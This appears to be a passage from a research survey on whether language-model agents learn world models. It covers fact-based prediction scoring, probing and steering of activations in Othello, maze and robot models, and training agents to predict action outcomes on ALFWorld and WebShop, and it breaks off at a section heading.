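Suppose the true next state is "The mug is on the countertop. The fridge is closed. The apple is inside the fridge." and a model predicts "The mug is inside the fridge. The fridge is closed. The apple is on the countertop." The two texts contain the same words the same number of times, so the prediction's score would be perfect if it were based on shared words. An agent that relied on the prediction would look for the apple in the wrong place.

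*MEMWM* (2026), from which this example is adapted, proposes comparing facts instead of words. Its measure, Structured State Fidelity, first turns each text into a list of facts, such as "apple in fridge" or "fridge closed". It then takes the share of predicted facts that are true (precision) and the share of true facts that the model predicted (recall), and combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

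In the kitchen example, one of the three predicted facts is true and the model found one of the three true facts, so the score is 1/3. For shopping pages, the score instead weights fields such as product identifiers, prices and options.

The study tested the measure by altering real observations from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (which Li and colleagues call SciWorld) and WebShop. Harmless rewording scored 0 on exact match and 1 on the new measure. Swapping objects or locations left word overlap at 0.925 on average, while the new measure fell to 0.151. Word overlap was most misleading for WebShop pages with wrong product identifiers, where it stayed at 0.989 because the rest of the page had hardly changed.

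The researchers had designed these errors. An annotator who couldn't see any of the scores also judged whether 200 real predictions had kept the important facts. The new measure agreed best with those judgements, but in ALFWorld word overlap separated good predictions from bad ones nearly as well (0.977 against 0.995, where 1 is perfect). Word overlap may therefore be adequate for comparing models that make ordinary mistakes, but misleading when one wrong detail decides the next action.

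Researchers still have to decide which facts matter when they score a prediction. In WebShop, the study reported that giving a trained 4-billion-parameter predictor a memory of past experience improved its score by 0.070, but by only 0.010 when every field was weighted equally. Memory helped under every weighting tried, but how much it helped depended heavily on what the researchers thought a shopper needs to know.

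Using a language model to extract the facts can also inflate scores. In pilot checks on ScienceWorld, one such extractor sometimes filled in what a corrupted prediction should have contained, and some deliberately wrong predictions received a perfect score. The researchers switched to fixed rules for common sentences, with a language model only as a fallback, and the highest score for a corrupted prediction fell to 0.25. A judge that grades whole observations could make the same mistake. Zuo and colleagues reduce the risk by showing their judge the real observation, but they also tell it to accept plausible guesses about software that was already on the machine. An agent deciding whether to upgrade a package may only need to know which version is already installed.

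### What a good prediction score establishes

Good scores on these tests are evidence that a model predicts outcomes, and the evidence is strongest when the data include different actions from the same state. Wang and colleagues collected every valid action along a solution to each game, but they report only average accuracy on a sample, so we can't tell how often GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of two different actions from the same state. AgentWorldBench provides weaker evidence because it usually includes only the action that the agent took, so a model could score some points by predicting what competent agents tend to see next.

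It is harder to show that a model learned from actions and their outcomes. General models may have read about these environments, and household objects are common in text. The fine-tuned models provide better evidence, because their accuracy rose as Li and colleagues trained them on more records of interaction. They had not just memorised floor plans, because they also coped with new room layouts and new types of room in ALFWorld. Agents there succeeded about as often in simulation as in the real environment. But GPT-4o chose most of the actions in those records, and the household rules were familiar. A model's improvement after three examples is even more ambiguous. GPT-5's accuracy on TextWorld rose from 9.2% to 44.3%, but the examples may have taught it little more than the game's phrasing.

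None of these scores shows that a model uses its predictions to act. At the WebShop checkout, a prediction did affect the outcome, but a separate model made it and a fixed rule blocked the purchase. Li and colleagues' results also show that a model's skill at prediction can differ greatly from its skill at acting. Without examples, GPT-5 was the worst of seven general models at predicting ALFWorld, at 35.1%, yet it was the best at acting there, completing 91% of its tasks. Exact-match scoring probably explains part of this gap, since GPT-5 rose to second place in prediction after seeing three examples. But GPT-4o-mini, which then scored 63.8% at prediction to GPT-5's 67.1%, completed only 7.7% of the tasks. GPT-5 may have acted better because it used better predictions than it wrote down, planned better with similar ones, or relied on good habits.

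## What is found inside the models

In the household game, GPT-5 acted well while writing poor predictions. We can't determine from its output alone what it computed before each move, so researchers also look inside the networks. A language model is a stack of layers, and at every token each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the list has 2,880 numbers.

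Suppose we want to know whether a model at a terminal keeps track of whether pandas is installed. We collect 1,000 sessions, half of them with pandas installed, and record the activation just before the model writes a command. We then train a probe on 800 of the sessions. A linear probe learns one weight for each number and computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. A positive score means "installed". If the probe is right in 95% of the other 200 sessions, the activation contains the information.

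A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. For example, if the terminal printed "Successfully installed pandas" earlier, the activations could carry a trace of that line that has no effect on the model's next command. A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to give words random labels and see whether the same kind of probe can learn those too.

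To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation and let the rest of the network run. Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction:

new h = h + α × w / (length of w)

Here α sets the strength of the push. If we push towards "not installed" and the model tries to install pandas again, the information influences its choice. Activation patching instead copies an activation from another run, such as a session without pandas. A large enough push in any direction can disturb the output, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with an equally large push in a random direction.

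### Reading and editing a game board

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. A player places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's own. A list of moves records where the players placed their discs, but not which discs flipped. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on such lists to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

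They then trained probes that could read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. These probes had to be non-linear, which left some doubt about whether they were computing part of the board state themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed much of that doubt by showing that linear probes were enough when the discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. This coding suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

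To test whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it. Suppose D4 is black, D5 is white and D6 is empty. Black can play at D6 because the move traps the white disc. The researchers leave the list of moves unchanged and alter the activation until the probe classifies D5 as black. If no other line makes D6 legal, a network that uses its internal board should stop predicting D6. The predicted moves changed to match the edited boards, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) regards as strong evidence that the network computes its predictions from an internal stand-in for the board.

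The board is a state representation, but it is closely tied to action because the network has to compute what each past move did to keep it up to date, including flips that aren't recorded in the list of moves. The experiment doesn't show that the network computes the results of several possible moves before choosing one. Its task was to continue a record of somebody else's game, not to win.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found regularities across the separate directions for squares and colours, and checked them with the same kind of edit. According to *LaGO* (2026), Jin and Rinard (2024) showed that sequence models can also encode future configurations of an environment.

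### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict legal moves well without having a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and could usually find a route between two points.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent with each other. If two routes end at the same junction and have the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, some continuations should be legal after only one. The networks often failed these tests, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained streets that don't exist. Performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours.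 An agent faces the same problem whenever an action goes wrong and leaves it in a situation that was rare in its training data.

Studies of board games and routes found that networks trained on random legal actions develop better internal models than networks trained on expert actions, probably because a network trained only on good moves needs to represent only what helps predict them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues described a different test, the inductive-bias probe. They gave a trained network small amounts of data for a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that has organised its knowledge around the true state should treat two inputs alike when they share that state. A network that predicted planetary orbits well did not apply Newton's law when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, and the law it seemed to follow varied with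 the data. In Othello, networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves.

This result is compatible with the successful probes and edits. The activations can encode the disc positions, and these can affect the predicted moves, while the network generalises to new tasks using something coarser, such as which moves are legal. An agent's knowledge could likewise work for familiar goals but transfer poorly to new ones.

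### Reading the outcome of an action not yet taken

A probe finds a world model in this report's sense only if it can decode what an action would change. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) came close to this in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned gemma2-9b-instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on plans for problems such as stacking blocks. In the basic version, each example contained the goal, the starting state and a list of valid actions, but no intermediate states.

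The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action in turn, valid or not. For each one, they recorded the activations at the action's tokens and trained linear probes on them to predict whether the action was valid and which facts would hold after it. This meets a requirement of the first test, because the action changes while everything before it stays the same.

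The probes could recover validity and some but not all of the facts. The validity result is more convincing because the words "pick up block A" already suggest that the hand will hold block A, whereas judging whether the action is possible requires knowing whether another block is on top. Some models whose output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly still separated them internally. Training on random walks that covered many states generally gave the best results. Emami and colleagues relied on probes and output probabilities, so the study shows that the fine-tuned models contain this information but not that they use it to plan.

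A probe can also receive the candidate action itself, as in robot models. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, distinguish reading a quantity now, such as the height of a cup, from reading its value after a proposed movement:

value after action u = h · γ(u)

The weights γ now depend on the action. Jeong and colleagues proved that suitable representations can exist for a broad class of physical systems. They also found that in OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model, linear probes of this kind were competitive with much more flexible ones. But the probe, rather than the model, may be making the prediction. If the activation contains the cup's current height, a probe that has learned that "lift 10 cm" adds 10 cm can work out the future height even if the model hasn't predicted it. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*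 (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) reduced a similar worry by using the embeddings as a baseline. Probes predicted the change from one state to the next better from activations inside OpenVLA than from the embeddings.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether a model can learn what actions do from its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its weights fixed, read a record of controlled interventions and then a yes-or-no question about which target an action affected or how long the effect took to appear. A linear decoder recovered a substantial amount of this information from the final layer, so the model had extracted something about the actions' effects from the record.

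Other probes predict success instead of a next state. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model starts answering, whether its answer will be correct. These probes may only be detecting hard questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem for agents by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. Even accurate predictions of failure would not show that the model represents which action will cause it.

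### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined behavioural tests with probes in a language-model agent, gpt-oss-20b. The agent saw a text map of a maze, between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares in size, and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference to performance, so the agent hadn't simply learned to favour certain directions.

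Changing the consequences of an action revealed more. In one maze the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever after doing so has stopped being useful, though when the key was out of the way, the agent collected it in only a minority of runs.

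The researchers trained probes to predict the contents of every square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small non-linear network identified about 70% of squares correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on 11 × 11 mazes. A linear probe reached 39.1% on mazes of that size. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often marked several neighbouring squares as well. Accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards.

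The researchers next worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal there, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They concluded that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but two things weaken the evidence. In an open maze, two of the four moves are often optimal, so an error has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. Also, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal in the real maze, averaged over maze sizes, which is more than on the decoded maps, so the model must have had information about the maze that the probe missed.

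A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its early guesses to work out later ones. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the agent reasoned, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Larger decoders were no better overall, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself.

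These are planned actions, not predicted results, and a list of moves could come from habit. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises the related problem that information about the future may be readable because it helps with the present prediction. For example, if a model walking down a corridor only recognises the corridor, a decoder could still guess that several identical moves will follow.

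The patching results did not settle how the model used its map. The researchers took pairs of mazes that required different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers did change it, but only at the map's tokens or immediately before the answer. The effect at the map's tokens is unsurprising, because replacing every layer there is almost the same as showing the model another map.

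### Having the information and acting against it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed up with the same model in a single 9 × 9 maze with a key and a door, analysing 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. Before the model reasoned, probes correctly identified whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open in every held-out case. They also located the agent within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time. After the model reasoned, accuracy fell to about 89% for the key and door and to 60.8% for position.

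Okcu and colleagues measured a belief-action gap to separate mistakes about the state from failures to act on what the model had represented. They treated the probe's output as the model's belief about its position and inferred from its past choices how much it valued each state. The gap is the expected value of the best move given that belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made.

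In an invented example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, 1.48 less than the 3.95 expected from moving up. If the agent could learn its exact position before choosing, the expected value would be 5.34, so uncertainty about its position lowers the expected value by a further 1.39.

Across all decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs even though those beliefs became less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't improve the model's actions just by making its beliefs about the maze more precise.

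The size of the gap depends on a weak estimate of what the model values. With four moves to choose from, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values for the two stages, so part of the fall could come from measuring each stage against different values. They also used the maze's true rules to find where each move leads, so the gap can't show whether the model itself had predicted the result.

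Questioning the model gave more direct evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly said that the way was blocked when asked separately. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the question may have prompted a check that the model hadn't made when it moved. They do show that the model can correctly report an obstacle when asked and still walk into it. The full set of questions also covered what each move would cause, but Okcu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for those answers.

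The researchers then tried to change the model's decision, either by altering its written reasoning or by editing the activations over the last 12 tokens of that reasoning. Probes on these activations could predict how firmly the model had decided.

| Change | Share of cases in which the model switched to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence saying that its second choice is correct | 62.5% to 100%, depending on its confidence |
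| Push the activations towards the intended action | 3.6% |
| Push them equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Copy a small part of the activations from another decision | 0% |
| Copy the whole 12-token state from another decision | 20.8% at the best layer |

The targeted push did no better than the random one. Copying the whole state worked more often, but that is weak evidence that the state contains a belief or a prediction. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the whole state just before an answer has to carry whatever the later layers need to produce that answer, so it is not very surprising that copying it sometimes works. In that study, copying the whole state gave the donor's answer a probability of 0.700.

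Okcu and colleagues caution that their failed edits don't show that the model doesn't use the information. They tried only particular layers and directions, and they knew of no direction that reliably steers this model, so they couldn't check that their method works. The relevant information may be spread over many layers, as the earlier maze study also suggested. Even a successful edit would have shown only that they could change which move the model chooses, not what it predicts the move will do.

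Steering works better in some other settings. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that steering can switch a model between calling a tool and not calling it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to read whether a model needs a tool for a question. The probes scored 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but here too the models often failed to act on this information.

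An edit can also change a model's output for the wrong reason. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that a model's representation of a hidden state overlaps with its representation of the next token. Editing the first may therefore change the output directly, so the researchers also pushed in directions that don't change the next-token prediction. Experiments on agents need the same precaution, because a push meant to change an expected outcome may only make one command more likely.

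### Changing the memories and reasons in the prompt

Editing the model's written reasoning changed its action much more easily than editing its activations. But the sentence Okcu and colleagues added said which move was correct, so the model may just have followed it like an instruction. In another experiment, they combined the map from one decision with the reasoning from a different one. The model gave the action that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that matched the map only 0.13 to 0.17. The written reasoning therefore affects the choice and can outweigh the map.

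Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested this dependence on a large scale. The prompts contained stated memories, reasons, vetoes and summaries of the agent's own state, and the model had to choose one of six responses, such as option A, option B or a veto. Jia changed the item that should determine the response and checked whether the response changed too. In other trials, Jia changed only irrelevant details, which should not have affected the response.

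In tests on four open-weight models, accuracy with the correct items was 89.5 percentage points higher than with items taken from another case, and 55 points higher than with no such items. In a stricter test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing all the decisive information cut accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. A less thorough removal had lowered accuracy across the four models by only about four points on average, so researchers can easily misjudge whether they have removed a piece of information.

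The responses depended on the stated information, but the task could be easy. In one experiment, the decisive item contained the code for the correct action. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max scored 100% when they saw only that item, which they could have done by copying the code. When Jia substituted an item from another case, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. An agent that understood what the item was for should have noticed that it came from another case.

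Outside these artificial choices, Jia's measure also helped to predict whether a model would find the file that needed changing, across 300 real software issues and six models. Adding it to other predictors raised their score from 0.873 to 0.935, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance.

Jia uses "causal" to describe the prompt's effect on the response and makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model. Most of the items were reasons and commitments, not predictions of what an action would do. The method could easily be adapted to edit a model's written predictions, as long as the edited text gave no advice about what to do.

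## Training a model to predict, then measuring how it acts

Okcu and colleagues had little success changing their model's moves by editing its activations. Researchers can instead intervene through training. They take two copies of the same model, train one on the outcomes of actions, treat both identically otherwise, and compare how often each completes its tasks. If the copy with the extra training completes them more often, something it learned from those outcomes has changed its choices.

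This is the most direct causal test of the second and third questions, because the experimenter decides which copy learns from outcomes. But the extra training also exposes the model to more text from the environment, gives it practice with the environment's formats, and may lead it to explore more. Any of these could raise its success rate without improving its predictions, so the strength of the evidence depends on what the researchers held fixed. A gain also doesn't show that the model predicts before each action, since the training could have given it better habits instead.

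### Adding outcomes to imitation

Developers often train agents by imitation, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to copy an expert's action in each state. The model never sees what the other actions would have done. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, went back to the expert's states, tried other actions there and recorded what happened. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put two books on a bed and is at a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. If the agent examines a drawer instead, the environment returns "Nothing happens", and if it checks its inventory, it sees that it is carrying nothing.

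The model first trains to predict these replies and then to imitate the expert, using the same weights for both. Each stage lowers one of these losses:

- prediction loss = −Σ log P(next state | state, action)
- imitation loss = −Σ log P(expert action | state)

The sums run over all the examples, and neither stage uses a reward. The next state is a piece of text, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

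In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues started from 21,031 expert steps and tried eight other actions at each. Together with the expert's own actions, these made 189,279 prediction examples. For this prediction training, they drew the other actions at random from the list of permitted actions, although they present such actions as the agent's own proposals. In several environments, the model did propose at least some of them. The ALFWorld result is evidence of learning from actions and their outcomes, but not specifically from the model's own choices.

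The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, except for SearchQA, where they measure how well the answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation alone | Prediction, then imitation |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 17.2% | 25.0% |
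| BFCLv3 (several rounds of tool calls) | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| SearchQA (questions that need a search engine) | 41.0 | 44.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% |

Scores rose with prediction training in all 24 combinations of three models and eight environments, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. In unfamiliar ALFWorld settings, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 63.3% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than in familiar ones. Of the other two models, one gained 3.1 points in unfamiliar settings and 5.5 in familiar ones, and the other gained 6.2 and 4.7, so prediction training doesn't always help more when the setting is new.

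Learning from outcomes also reduced the need for expert demonstrations. An agent that also learned from outcomes did better than one that imitated all the demonstrations, using only an eighth of them on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. Prediction training helped more as it covered more actions in each state, as we would expect if the outcomes themselves were useful. The advantage remained after further training with a reward for completing the task. Llama-3.1-8B then reached 91.4% on WebShop if it had first trained on prediction, and 80.5% if it had first trained only on imitation.

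Zhang and colleagues say they kept the total number of training updates the same with and without prediction, so that longer training couldn't explain the gains. Their ALFWorld figures seem inconsistent with this. At the stated batch size of 16, one pass through the prediction examples would take about 11,800 updates, while two passes through the expert steps would take only about 2,600.

### Rewarding predictions that are close enough

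The prediction loss penalises every wrong token, including those no model could get right. An agent that walks to a countertop in ALFWorld might see "a fork 2, a fork 1, a mug 2", and nothing could have told it those numbers in advance. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) replaces the loss with a reward for predictions that have roughly the right meaning:

reward = 1 if 1 − cos(E(predicted state), E(real state)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

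E is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine (cos) measures how similar two lists are and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In ALFWorld τ was 0.2, so the model received the reward if the cosine between the embeddings of its prediction and the real observation exceeded 0.8.

For each example, the model reasons and writes eight predictions. Suppose two of them earn the reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training makes the two good predictions more likely, with a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the other six less likely, with a weight of about −0.6. If all eight earn the reward, the model can't learn from differences between them. This is one reason to drop easy examples, and the researchers dropped most of them. The model collected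 all the data by attempting tasks, with no expert and no reward for finishing them.

The training improved the model's predictions. Two annotators, who didn't know which predictions came from the trained model, judged whether each one contained everything critical to the task. On ALFWorld, the share that met this standard rose from 11% to 67%. The model's average success rate when acting also rose from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ²-Bench, another customer-service test, a different model improved from 31.9% to 38.8%, and its share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

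*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ALFWorld experiment. The table shows both studies' success rates in unfamiliar settings, averaged over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B. "Supervised" means training with the prediction loss, and "by reinforcement" means training with the similarity reward.

| Training | *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* | Xu and colleagues |
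|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| Supervised prediction | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Prediction by reinforcement | 29.2% | 31.8% |
| Task reward | 79.2% | 71.9% |
| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 82.3% | 55.2% |
| Prediction by reinforcement, then task reward | 90.1% | 81.8% |

Training the model to predict by reinforcement about doubled the success rate in the replication. Training on the task reward was far more effective, but it worked better still when prediction training came first. In unfamiliar settings, the prediction training added 10.9 points to the success rate in the original study and 9.9 in the replication, compared with 4.6 and 2.4 points in familiar settings. A world model should help most in unfamiliar settings, because habits that work in one set of rooms may not work in another.

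The replication is probably not fully independent, because Xu and colleagues followed the original training setup and the two teams seem to share a researcher, Xiao Yu. Both results come from one small model in one environment. On τ²-Bench, the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, had difficulty turning prediction training into better actions, while two stronger models improved. A model may therefore need a certain level of skill before it can act on what it has learned about outcomes.

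### What changed in the weights

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of how the two kinds of training fit together. A language model consists largely of matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and training adds an update to each matrix. Any such update is a sum of simple pieces:

change in output = s × (v · h) × u

Here h is the incoming list. The piece measures how strongly h matches a pattern v, then adds another pattern, u, in proportion to the match, scaled by s.

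The agent had trained first on prediction and then on the task reward. The researchers removed parts of the second update and tested the agent again. The full agent succeeded 81.8% of the time in unfamiliar settings. When they kept only the part of the second update that read from the prediction update's 500 strongest input patterns, the agent still succeeded 79.7% of the time. When they kept only the part that wrote to the prediction update's 500 strongest output patterns, success fell to 56.8%, not much better than the 49.5% with random patterns. Removing only this output part did no harm, and the agent succeeded 84.9% of the time.

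So the two stages read much the same inputs but mostly write different outputs. They may use the same facts about the situation, such as what the agent is holding, for different purposes, but the analysis doesn't show what any of the patterns mean. The contribution of prediction training is also compact, since keeping only the strongest piece of each prediction update lowered the final agent's score by no more than about ten points.

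If the second stage trains the model on different outputs, it may leave intact what the model learned in the first. To check this, Xu and colleagues measured how spread out each model's guesses were as it predicted real observations token by token. Prediction training made the guesses more concentrated, and most of this effect lasted through training on the task reward. Training on the task reward alone made the model much better at acting, but it left the model's guesses about what its actions would do more spread out than the untrained model's. Concentrated guesses can still be wrong, so this measures confidence more than accuracy.

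### Why supervised prediction training sometimes does harm

In both studies, supervised prediction training cut success in unfamiliar settings to 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of loss but saw improvements everywhere. The experiments differ in their data, when the researchers measured success, and what training followed.

The 2.1% is the success rate immediately after prediction training, whereas Zhang and colleagues report results only after the model has also imitated the expert. A model trained only to write observations, with its reasoning left blank, may stop producing sensible actions, and later imitation could restore them. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, later training on the task reward did restore them, raising the success rate to 82.3%, slightly above the 79.2% from training on the task reward alone. But in the replication, the success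 rate recovered only to 55.2%, well below the 71.9% from the task reward alone, so later training doesn't always undo the harm.

The studies also used different data. Zhang and colleagues started from states that an expert had reached, and in ALFWorld they tried only permitted actions. In the other two studies, a weak model collected the data, and 43.2% of its actions were invalid. Such data can also ruin reinforcement learning. When the original researchers stopped filtering out easy examples, many of which came from invalid actions, success after training to predict by reinforcement fell from 32.6% to 2.9%. Removing the filter did little harm when the data was clean and came from scripted runs.

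But poor data can't be the whole explanation. In the original study, the supervised and reinforcement versions trained on the same filtered examples, and only the supervised one collapsed. Supervised prediction training also damaged abilities unrelated to ALFWorld. The model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 67.2 after supervised training and only to 74.9 after reinforcement. The harm varied with the model and the task. On τ²-Bench, supervised prediction training lowered success from 31.9% to 27.9%, a drop not much larger than the variation between runs.

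The same researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' method, with expert data and imitation. It made little difference. Success was 83.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 82.5% for imitation alone, and 43.3% on τ²-Bench, compared with 43.7%. They describe combining the prediction and expert examples into one dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on one and then the other, so the order may matter. Their imitation baseline also left less room to improve, since it reached 84.9% in familiar ALFWorld settings, compared with the 78.1% that Zhang and colleagues report for the same model.

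The results are compatible because supervised prediction training can wreck a model's ability to act, and training on actions afterwards can repair much of the damage. The 24 improvements out of 24 make it seem more certain than it is that the model ends up better off than it would have with imitation alone. To settle this, researchers could train the collapsed model on the expert demonstrations and compare it with a fresh copy trained only on those demonstrations.

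### Learning to predict and act at the same time

An agent that trains on a task reward already produces the data for prediction training, because every action in its attempts is followed by an observation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use both in the same update:

total loss = task-reward loss + λ × prediction loss

The weight λ is 1 minus the ratio of the average reward to the maximum reward. If a quarter of the attempts at a task succeed, λ is 0.75, and it falls to zero as the agent masters the task. The prediction loss covers only the 75% of actions the model was least certain about.

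Lu and colleagues also changed the prediction loss to reduce the influence of unpredictable tokens. Under the usual loss, the push on a correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A random product code with p = 0.001 therefore gets a push of 0.999. They instead used a loss of 1 − p, which gives a push of p(1 − p), or about 0.001 for the product code and 0.13 for a token with p = 0.15. They skipped any token with p above 0.2 on the grounds that the model had learned it well enough.

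Adding prediction to the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop. A stronger reinforcement learning method left less room for improvement on ALFWorld, where prediction added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. On questions that required a search engine, prediction raised average scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points. When the smallest model was trained on ALFWorld and tested in unfamiliar settings there, prediction raised its success rate from 66.7% to 76.3%.

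Models trained with the usual loss did worse than models with no prediction training, succeeding on 68.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 57.2% of WebShop tasks. This supports the view that training a model to reproduce unpredictable details can interfere with how it acts. Xu and colleagues got a mixed result when they added the usual loss during task-reward training to a model that had already learned to predict by reinforcement. Its success rate rose from 87.0% to 90.4% in familiar settings but fell from 81.8% to 79.5% in unfamiliar ones.

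*Qwen-AgentWorld* applied prediction training on a far larger scale, with more than 10 million records of interaction. It used this training as a warm-up before reinforcement learning and reports improvements on seven agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Verified. These tasks are much closer to real software work than ALFWorld is. But the warm-up also included specialised professional texts, and the paper notes that predicting observations exercises reasoning, instruction following and the handling of long contexts. An agent could benefit from any of these without learning much about what its commands do, so the result is weaker evidence that the agent learned what its actions do than its scale might suggest.

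### Using predictions to decide what to reinforce

Training can also use predictions to judge actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must clean a plate and put it in a cabinet but puts it away dirty. The agent gets no reward at the end and no information about which step was wrong.

Their method, WM-PPO, adds a world model to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO already includes a critic, a network that estimates the chance of success from a given state. At each step, the agent samples several actions and carries out one. The world model predicts what each of them would lead to, and the critic evaluates the results:

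value of an action = critic's estimated chance of success from the predicted next state

Training then favours the actions with higher values, including some that the agent never carried out. It gives more weight to comparisons if similar ones have matched real outcomes earlier. With about the same amount of real interaction, the success rate was 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for PPO, and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 39.3% for PPO. The trained agent also completed the necessary steps more often before putting an object in place.

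A smaller experiment shows more clearly that the predicted outcomes mattered. Gao and colleagues had a partly trained agent play 500 new games. At each decision, they used the world model and critic to pick the best of the agent's sampled actions. They then trained the agent for one round to make those actions more likely, without any task reward. Its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. When they instead trained the agent on whichever action it had sampled most often, with the same data and number of updates, its success rate was 56.9%.

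Some of the useful knowledge came from ordinary pretraining. In a related test, the critic chose among the agent's actions during play. The success rate was 66.4% with a world model trained on the game and 61.7% with one without that training. Picking the most common action gave 56.9%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on training on the game.

WM-PPO is good evidence that predicted outcomes can improve an agent's choices, but the agent itself may not be predicting them. The world model is a separate set of weights added to the same base model, and the finished agent acts without it. The agent may have learned only a set of good responses, like the engineer's table of dial settings.

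### Testing other explanations for the gains

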